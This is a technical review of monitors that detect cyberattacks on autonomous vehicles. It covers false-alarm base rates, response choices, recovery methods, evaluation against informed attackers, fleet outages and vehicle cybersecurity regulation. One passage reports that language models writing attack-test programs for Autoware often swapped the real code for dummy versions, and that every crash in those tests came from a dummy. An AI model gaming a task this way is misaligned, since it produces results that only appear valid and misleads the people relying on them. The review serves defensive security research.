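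Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested a rule of this kind in simulation. They added false objects to the perception output and required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking could start. This cut false emergency braking by 63.7%, probably because most of the false objects were brief. In 72.6% of the false stops that occurred without the rule, the object lasted less than 0.3 seconds. An attacker who knew the rule would make the object last longer.

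Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one normal record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Improving the detection rate barely helps, because nearly all the records are normal. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

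Attacks on vehicles are probably much rarer than Axelsson's two intrusions a day. Suppose a vehicle is attacked once in 100,000 hours of driving. Two false alarms an hour would then mean 200,000 false alarms for each real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in 3.6 billion checks. No published detector has come close to demonstrating such a rate, and demonstrating it would take hundreds of thousands of hours of testing.

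A monitor that raises false alarms can still be useful if most of its alarms trigger only a minor response. Faults and bad weather cause many of these false alarms, which can still alert the vehicle to bad data. For example, an alarm set off by a dirty LiDAR correctly warns of a problem with the data, even though there is no attack.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A response is worthwhile when the harm it would probably prevent exceeds the harm it would probably cause. If *p* is the probability that the data are dangerously wrong, *L* the loss that the response would prevent and *c* the cost of responding for no reason, the monitor should act when

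*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Suppose *L* is 1,000 units. Gathering more evidence costs 1 unit, slowing down costs 10 and an emergency stop costs 100. The thresholds are then 0.1%, 1% and 9%. In the timeline, the strange connection justifies gathering more evidence, and the gap in the scans justifies slowing down. The disagreement with the radar passes the threshold for an emergency stop, but an ordinary stop based on the radar distance removes the same danger at a lower cost.

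| Response | Suitable when | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more evidence | The danger is still some distance away | The vehicle loses time it needs for braking |
| Exclude a sensor | Several independent sources contradict it | The monitor excludes a good sensor and keeps the false one |
| Restore software | A file has changed | The intruder changes it again |
| Switch to a fallback | The main function is unreliable | The fallback uses the same false data |
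| Slow down | The cause is unclear | Faster traffic has to react |
| Stop | No trustworthy way of driving remains | The vehicle blocks the road or another vehicle hits it |

A monitor can actively gather evidence. When a sensor's readings might be false, Andersson and Dán's system makes a small control movement, chosen so that genuine and false readings should differ clearly. On a road, the monitor could request brief, gentle braking. Accurate LiDAR scans would show the change in speed at once, while scans delayed by half a second would show it half a second after the inertial sensor did. The movement would have to be safe whether or not the readings are genuine, as Andersson and Dán require of their system.

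A monitor needs more than two sources to decide which sensor to exclude. If the LiDAR and the radar measure different distances to an object, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong, and an attacker who controls the LiDAR would benefit if the monitor dropped the radar. Until a third source shows which sensor is wrong, the vehicle can plan for the nearer of the two distances.

Slowing down can prevent many collisions without making journeys much longer. In one of Ganiuly and colleagues' highway simulations, the car ahead briefly disappeared from perception, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. A cautious mode that reduced speed when perception became unstable lowered this to 9.4% and lengthened the average journey by 6.8%.

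The monitor also needs a rule for leaving the cautious mode. When detections alternated from frame to frame, the simulated vehicle repeatedly braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs. A monitor that cancels its response as soon as an alarm clears could cause the same behavior, and an attacker could provoke it by switching the attack on and off. Requiring a longer period without alarms before leaving the mode would prevent this.

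### When stopping is what the attacker wants

An attacker who can trigger the monitor may be able to stop the vehicle without deceiving the planner. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) reports a test on a military-style autonomous vehicle with hidden malware in its LiDAR. When the malware made the LiDAR report an error, the vehicle made an emergency stop. False points in the LiDAR data made it abandon its route. The vehicle's cameras prevented neither outcome. Both responses are safe for the vehicle itself, but they let the attacker control when it drives.

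A sudden stop can also cause a crash. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), false objects created by mirrors made a test vehicle travelling at 8 km/h stop so abruptly that a following car would probably have hit it in real traffic. Other stops last a long time. In one of Wan and colleagues' simulations, cardboard boxes beside the road stopped the vehicle, and it still had not moved about 30 minutes later.

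The danger grows when a whole fleet uses the same rule. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Some passengers were reportedly trapped for nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Vehicles stalled on overpasses and elevated roads (Gioino, 2026). Police received no reports of injuries, but videos showed other vehicles had hit some of the taxis from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

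A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the vehicles had lost contact with the company's servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule that made them stop where they were. Baidu had not published the cause by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described a partial return to service in the suburbs. Nothing in these reports points to an attack, but an attacker who could cut the same connection, or trigger the same alarm in every vehicle, might produce the same result.

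Asking a human for help does not solve the problem when many vehicles ask at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat dark signals as four-way stops, but some asked remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that stopped taxis also blocked one another, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

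Several design choices make forcing a vehicle to stop less attractive to attackers. The vehicle can leave the traffic lane before it stops, if its position estimate is still trustworthy. It can decide locally, without waiting for a server. An emergency stop can require confirmation from a source that the suspected attacker does not control. The operator can watch for the same alarm in many vehicles at once, which would suggest a software fault or a coordinated attack. Even with these measures, a vehicle that refuses to stop without strong evidence will sometimes keep driving during a real attack.

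Repeated false alarms can also help an attacker. Axelsson mentions that security circles have long known that the best time to get around an ordinary alarm system is during normal operation, when staff are more used to false alarms. Someone who harmlessly triggers a vehicle's monitor every day might persuade the operator to raise its threshold.

### Recovering without stopping

Recent recovery methods try to keep the vehicle under control using the data that remain trustworthy. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes an early example, DeLorean, which works out which sensors are under attack and replaces only their readings with estimates based on the vehicle's earlier states. When several sensors were under attack, the diagnosis had a true-positive rate of 96% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

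Such estimates are sometimes called virtual sensors. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a drone that receives false satellite signals and calculates too high an altitude. The drone detects that this altitude conflicts with its control commands, predicts its altitude from a physical model instead, and returns to a safe height. Recovery improved when the drone also used data from sensors the attacker had not reached. The paper notes that earlier methods need someone to choose safe destinations before the journey, which is difficult when conditions change. This would be even harder for a car, because an empty shoulder may fill with stopped traffic a minute later.

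Virtual sensors work only briefly because prediction errors accumulate, as they did with SAVIOR's bicycle model. Andersson and Dán saw the same problem when they compared their method with one that ignores all sensors during an attack and relies on prediction. In the longer attacks, the pole fell in every run with the prediction-only method, even though the researchers signalled to it when each attack ended.

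Andersson and Dán's method removes only the sensors that are probably under attack. It then uses stored measurements from before that decision to recalculate the current state without the suspect data, which removes errors that had already entered the estimate. Over 50 runs of each attack, it failed much less often than the alternatives. Small test movements helped most in the two scenarios with attacks on several sensors. In one of these, attacks on the wheel sensor and the inertial sensor overlapped. After the wheel sensor attack ended, the version with test movements restored that sensor sooner than the version without them.

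These results are promising, but they come from a very simple system. The simulated cart has three sensors and four quantities to estimate, while a car has far more of both and shares the road with other people. The method also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the control commands or the monitor, so it does not cover many attackers who have broken into a vehicle's software.

*Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) avoids a separate diagnosis by using several versions of a controller for automated vehicles that follow one another. Each version uses a different set of sensors, and all produce the same command when no sensor is under attack. When their commands differ, the system switches to a version that the attack has not affected and resets the others. This requires enough spare sensors to keep at least one version unaffected.

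A vehicle can also recover by repairing the damaged data. *REVIVE* (2026) reconstructs camera images after someone has covered or dirtied the lens, so that an object detector can use them again. The paper advises against relying on a reconstruction when confidence is low, and recommends using other sensors, driving in a reduced mode or stopping safely instead. This caution is justified because a reconstructed image can show a plausible empty road where dirt on the lens hides a pedestrian.

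## Testing the monitor and judging whether it is good enough

Several of the best results for published monitors come from tests that favored the monitor. PhyScout and LD3 used settings chosen to suit their own trials, and AD² was trained on the same kinds of attack it later detected. To learn how a monitor would perform on the road, a team has to run tests that don't favor it.

### Splitting the recordings

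The team first records normal driving and divides the recordings into three sets. The monitor learns its baseline from the training set, and the team uses the tuning set to choose the alarm thresholds and the test set to measure false alarms. If the team uses the same drives for both of those steps, the false alarm rate will look too low, because the thresholds were chosen to suit those drives.

A common mistake is to assign individual frames to the training and test sets at random. A camera that records ten images a second on a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second takes one every metre, so neighboring images are nearly identical. If 80% of the frames go into the training set and 20% into the test set, the chance that both neighbors of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have a near-copy in the training set, so a model can score well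 by memorizing scenes. The overlapping ten-second windows in the Kia Soul recording may have had this effect.

Whole drives should therefore stay together, and the test drives should differ from the training drives in route, weather and software version. Adding one difference at a time shows which of them causes trouble, as in this invented example:

| Test data | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|
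| Random frames from the training drives | 0.4 |
| A new drive on a training route | 1.5 |
| A new route | 3 |
| A new route, in snow | 14 |
| A training route, with new driving software | 60 |

A team that stopped at the first row would release a monitor that fails in the first snowfall or after the next software update.

If the monitor learns from labeled attacks, the test should also include types of attack that were absent from training, because the graph method for company networks did badly on those.

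The team should count drives and attacks rather than frames, because fifty flagged frames from one attack are only one detection. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *T* hours, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* per hour (at 95% confidence). The team therefore needs about 300 hours without a false alarm to claim fewer than one per 100 hours. Similarly, it needs about 300 separate attacks without a miss to claim that the monitor detects more than 99% of attacks.

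### From recordings to a moving vehicle

In a replay test, the team alters recorded data and checks whether the monitor raises an alarm. Replay tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but the recorded vehicle cannot respond to the attack. LD3's main test had this weakness.

In a closed-loop simulation, the driving software acts on the altered data, the simulated vehicle moves, and its new position determines the next sensor readings. This feedback can weaken or strengthen an attack. A planner that updates ten times a second partly corrects a small distance error as the vehicle slows down, while a false satellite position is dangerous only because the controller steers by it. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, warns that tests limited to perception or to fixed images rarely expose weaknesses of this kind. Shared datasets and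 benchmarks are also scarce. Of the survey's 64 papers from 2020 or later that deal specifically with autonomous systems, 32 mainly concern defenses and only 4 mainly present a dataset or benchmark.

Each simulated scenario should run four times, with and without the attack and with the monitor on and off. These invented results are for 200 scenarios:

| | Crashes with monitor off | Crashes with monitor on |
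|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 2 |
| Attack | 60 | 24 |

The monitor prevented 36 of the 60 crashes, or 60%, but it also caused two by braking when nothing was wrong. Those two matter more when attacks are rare. If one drive in a million involved an attack, and ordinary drives were as difficult as these scenarios, the monitor would prevent an average of 0.18 crashes per million drives and cause 10,000. Ordinary drives are much easier, so it would cause far fewer crashes in practice, but a team that tests the monitor only on attacks would not find any of them.

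The team also has to confirm that each attack reached its target. Haque and colleagues used language models to write programs that would send hostile inputs to 740 suspicious places in Autoware's code. They confirmed no weaknesses, but they attribute this result to the test method and do not conclude that the code is safe. Many of the programs did not compile. When the better model repaired its programs, it often replaced the Autoware code with a dummy version, and all 37 crashes in the tests came from a dummy. A monitor test can go wrong in the same way. If a simulated attack never alters the data that the planner uses, the vehicle will drive safely whatever the monitor does.

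After simulation, the monitor should run on the vehicle's own computer, still with simulated sensor data. This reveals delays that don't appear on a desktop computer, because the monitor now shares a processor with perception and planning. Tests on a closed track, with soft dummies as obstacles, then add real sensor noise, tires and brakes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, treat the gap between simulators and real roads as a separate research problem. A few track tests can't measure how often a rare failure happens, but they can show whether the simulator's delays and braking distances are accurate.

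### Five measures

Accuracy is the share of all samples that a monitor classifies correctly. It depends on how many attacks the test happens to contain, and it leaves out time altogether. Five other measures are more useful:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False alarms per hour | Separate alarms in normal driving, divided by the hours driven |
| Time to alarm | Time from the first altered data to the alarm |
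| Time left | Time from the alarm to the last moment when a response can still prevent harm |
| Largest undetected deviation | The furthest an attack can move the vehicle from its proper path or speed without an alarm |
| Crashes prevented | Crashes with the monitor off minus crashes with it on, in the same scenarios |

An accurate monitor can still have no time left. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a car stopped 60 metres ahead when an attack removes the car from perception. The vehicle can brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs

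15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 5) = 25.5 metres

to stop. The alarm must therefore come within the first 34.5 metres, which take 2.3 seconds.

A monitor that examines three seconds of data before deciding detects 99% of these attacks, and one that decides after one second detects 90%.

| | Slow monitor | Fast monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 99% | 90% |
| Time to alarm | 3 s | 1 s |
| Distance to the car at the alarm | 15 m | 45 m |
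| Time left | −0.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Result after an alarm | Hits the car at 10 m/s | Stops 19.5 m short |
| Crashes prevented in 100 attacks | 0 | 90 |

The slow monitor reduces the speed of the impact by about a third, which could save lives, but it prevents no crashes. An average time to alarm can hide alarms that come too late. If half of the alarms come after 0.5 seconds and half after 3.5, the average is 2 seconds, which seems fast enough, yet half of the vehicles crash. A team should therefore report the share of attacks that the monitor detects in time.

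The largest undetected deviation only makes sense next to the false-alarm rate, because raising the threshold improves one and worsens the other. In this invented example, a car has 0.9 metres between its wheels and the lane line:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per hour | Largest undetected deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 12 | 0.4 m |
| 0.6 m | 0.5 | 0.7 m |
| 0.9 m | 0.01 | 1.1 m |

The highest threshold has by far the fewest false alarms, but it lets an attacker push the car over the lane line. Only the middle threshold keeps the car in its lane at a tolerable false-alarm rate, but its one false alarm every two hours would still be too many if each one stopped the car.

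### High accuracy, little protection

*Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025), a preprint that later appeared in the journal *Applied Sciences*, shows how much the results for detection and protection can differ. The researchers ran more than 160 episodes in the CARLA simulator with an end-to-end driving model that used a color camera and a depth camera. They tried seven attacks, including noise in the camera image, altered depth readings, false satellite positions and biased steering. They used filters to try to repair the sensor data. Separately, an anomaly detector trained only on normal driving scored images from the color camera and an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures.

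The abstract reports over 95% detection accuracy with fewer than 5% false positives. But attacks on the color and depth cameras still caused 30% to 45% trajectory drift after filtering. In one episode, the vehicle hit a traffic light during an attack, returned to its route, and crashed again during a later attack, even though the defenses were on. The researchers measured the vehicle's distance from its planned route but reported the drift as a percentage, so readers can't tell how many metres it strayed.

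The two results are compatible because the alarms had no effect on the driving. The researchers proposed that an alarm should hand control to a human operator or shut down the affected sensor, but left this to future work. The filters were therefore the vehicle's only protection, and the color camera's filter appears to have achieved little. The detector's average anomaly score was 0 in normal driving, 0.389 during the attack without the filter and 0.378 with it.

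This is not surprising, since the attack turned 80% of the pixels black or white. The filter replaced each damaged pixel using others in a window of at most 7 by 7 pixels, and even the largest window would have contained only about 10 intact pixels out of 49 on average. Such heavy damage is also very easy to detect, so the high accuracy is weak evidence of how well detection would work on subtler attacks, which the researchers say they did not fully explore.

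The event camera's results were less clear. Its score averaged 0.608 in normal driving, with a standard deviation of 0.121, and 0.758 under attack. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 5% of normal data would catch only about a third of the attacked data, so the 95% probably does not apply to this sensor. With the camera's filter on, the attacked data scored 0.552, so a monitor that received only filtered data would rate the attack as more normal than an ordinary drive. The researchers take the low score as a sign that the filter stabilized the data, but it would be safer to score the data before filtering too.

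Two of the attacks may not have tested anything. The driving model did not use the LiDAR, so false LiDAR objects could not have caused the needless braking that the paper's summary lists. The denial-of-service attack limited sensors to 20 updates a second, but the study collected sensor data only 10 times a second, so the limit as described should not have caused any delay.

The most successful defense compared the satellite position with inertial sensor readings and kept the vehicle from following false positions. This supports comparing components, at least for large position errors. The paper describes the false positions as significantly different from the real ones, so the result does not cover a slow drift away from the real position.

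### An attacker who knows the monitor

All the attacks in the CARLA study followed a fixed plan. A real attacker could buy a vehicle, study its monitor and adapt. The test should therefore include attacks by a separate team that has the monitor's design, trained models and thresholds. The team should have all of this because a monitor that depends on secrecy can fail across a whole fleet once its details leak.

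The testers search for the most harmful change that raises no alarm. One way to express this is to look for the change *x* that gives the highest value of

*H*(*x*) − λ × max(0, *A*(*x*) − τ)

where *H* is the harm, such as the sideways deviation in metres, *A* is the highest alarm score during the attack, τ is the alarm threshold, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Suppose τ is 1 and λ is 10. A change that moves the vehicle 2 metres with an alarm score of 1.4 gets 2 − 10 × 0.4 = −2. A change that moves it 0.8 metres with a score of 0.95 gets 0.8, so the search prefers the smaller deviation. The best result that raises no alarm is an estimate of the largest undetected deviation.

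When a monitor compares several components, the search must find an attack that passes every check at once. This is the main argument for such monitors, because a change that passes the camera check may fail the radar check. The test should also record which components the attacker had to control. A deviation of 0.8 metres is far more worrying if the attacker needs one false satellite signal than if they need control of the camera, the LiDAR and the radar.

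Failing to find a successful attack does not prove that the monitor is secure, because the search may be poor. The testers can check the search by switching the monitor off, which should let the attack succeed easily, and then raising the threshold in steps, which should allow increasingly large deviations. If neither happens, the test is faulty. They also have to repeat the search after every change to the monitor, because retraining a model on attacks that evaded it, as the researchers did with the Kia Soul data, does not rule out new ones.

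That 2025 work and the January 2026 defense that compares an object's appearance with its motion were both tested against an informed attacker. Both monitors did worse than against ordinary attacks, as PercepGuard had in 2023, but by very different amounts, so each new monitor needs its own test. Many recent monitors have no published test against an informed attacker, including TrackShield, AD² and the visual odometry method, all from 2025 or 2026.

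Tests with several attacks at once are also limited. Aion's developers attacked two sensors together, and Andersson and Dán attacked several, but on a simulated cart. Chen and colleagues simulated attacks with false distance and steering data and measured accidents, which is closer to what a vehicle's designer needs to know. None of these experiments tracked an intruder moving from one component to the next.

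The hardest case, an informed attacker who moves through several components while a monitor compares them, remains largely untested in this work. A team could start by simulating the five-stage attack. The attacker could choose how long to delay the LiDAR scans, how gradually to introduce the delay, and in what traffic to attack. The team would then report how many attacks the monitor detected in time and how many crashes it prevented.

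### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

Carmakers in many countries already have a legal duty to watch for attacks. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets cybersecurity conditions that a new type of vehicle must meet before an approval authority allows its sale. It covers ordinary cars as well as automated ones. The manufacturer has to:

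- take measures to detect and prevent attacks on vehicles of that type
- monitor continually, including vehicles already on the road, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs
- keep data that allow investigators to analyze attempted and successful attacks
- carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures before approval
- report the results of its monitoring to the authority at least once a year, and confirm that its protections still work

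The regulation lists several threats that a monitor of the driving system would look for, such as false satellite signals, malicious CAN messages, floods of messages and interference with sensors. It also lists the unauthorized deletion of event logs, which could remove the evidence that a monitor relies on.

The regulation requires manufacturers to monitor for attacks, but this does not prove that their monitors work. Its requirements set no minimum detection rate, no maximum number of false alarms and no time limit for an alarm. The authority checks documents to verify that the manufacturer can detect and respond to attacks. It must also test a vehicle, but only by sampling, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rates as high. If that assessment underrates the risk of delayed LiDAR scans, they may go untested.

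Authorities can set stricter requirements than the text. Each must describe the minimum performance levels it has adopted for the main requirements, and share them with other authorities through a secure database. An authority could therefore demand that a monitor detect certain attacks within a certain time. It can refuse approval when testing was insufficient, and withdraw a manufacturer's cybersecurity certificate, which lasts at most three years. But a buyer or passenger can't tell from the approval what performance level a particular monitor reached.

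Only a vehicle manufacturer can obtain this approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority. The manufacturer has to identify the risks from its suppliers and pass security requirements on to them. This matters for a monitor that compares components because it needs trustworthy data from the LiDAR, the radar and the brake controller, which often come from different companies.

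### Engineering standards

ISO/SAE 21434 is the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. It describes how a company should assess threats, set security goals, test its designs and handle new weaknesses after sale, but it does not prescribe a detection technology. Regulation No. 155 mentions it as an example of the specialist knowledge that an authority's staff should have.

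AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that develops shared software standards, has a more concrete specification for intrusion detection. Programs called security sensors report suspicious events to a manager program, which filters them, then stores them or forwards them to the carmaker's security staff. The specification standardizes how events are reported but lets each company decide how to detect attacks, so a car can follow it and still have poor detectors.

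The filters also need testing. One type drops events until enough of them have occurred within a set time. This spares the staff many false alarms, but it could also drop the single unexpected connection that came two minutes before the five-stage attack. Testers should check which weak signs get through the filters, because no later step can combine alarms that have been removed.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving

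In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test methods (including simulators) are credible, record safety data in the vehicle, and monitor and report its performance after sale. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

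The rules come in two forms. One is a UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them do. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, has no direct effect on manufacturers. As the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each participating country is expected to start adopting some or all of it into national law, but can decline if it gives its reasons.

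The tests in the new rules follow a sequence similar to the one for a monitor. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarizes the global regulation in *ADS* (2026). The summary lists virtual, track and real-world testing, followed by a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. However, according to a session record on the site, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

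This approach makes sense because a fixed test would soon be out of date, and manufacturers could tune their vehicles to pass it, much as researchers have tuned monitors to particular attacks. The drawback is that the result depends on how thoroughly the assessor questions the safety case. An assessor could ask for the figures a manufacturer needs in order to show that its monitor works: the false alarms per hour on new routes, the share of attacks detected in time, and the results against an informed attacker.

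The details of attack reporting were still under discussion during the drafting. One proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would replace the entry "safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any identified cybersecurity threat to such an electronic control unit (ECU). Manufacturers would then have to report threats before an attack succeeds. The proposal would also delete a separate entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel. Some such cases might still count as threats to a control unit, but a false object list that leads to a wrong plan is harder to classify.

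### Monitoring a fleet and disclosing the results

Running a new monitor on vehicles in service can supply evidence that a test track cannot. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 10 hours a day accumulates 300,000 hours of driving in a month. If the monitor runs on all of them but cannot brake or steer, the operator can count its false alarms across real roads, weather and traffic before giving it any control.

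Fleet data are much less useful for measuring missed attacks, because nobody knows how many attacks took place. To estimate the detection rate, the operator can add simulated attacks to copies of the recorded data and run the monitor on them offline. The recorded vehicle cannot respond in a replay test like this, so the operator would still need a simulator to estimate how many crashes the monitor would prevent.

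Most of this evidence stays private. Under Regulation No. 155, the yearly monitoring report goes to the authority, not the public, and the checks on a manufacturer's technical know-how are confidential. For the new automated driving rules, drafters have discussed guidance on confidentiality and publication, according to a status document on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* page. In the United States, NHTSA requires incident reports on automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance, and in 2026 it sought to renew this requirement in a streamlined form. These reports are useful for counting crashes, but a missed attack that causes no incident may never appear in them.

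Outside researchers cannot easily fill the gap. Haque and colleagues found that none of the six commercial systems they list, including those of Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye, makes available the source code and build tools needed for their analysis. Waymo has published parts of the method behind its safety case, but readers cannot tell from the method how often a particular monitor fails.

Operators can reasonably keep thresholds and detection rules secret, since an attacker could use them to stay just below the level that triggers an alarm. They have much less reason to withhold the number of false alarms per hour or the share of test attacks that a monitor detects in time. An operator could publish those two figures and let an independent laboratory check the rest in confidence.
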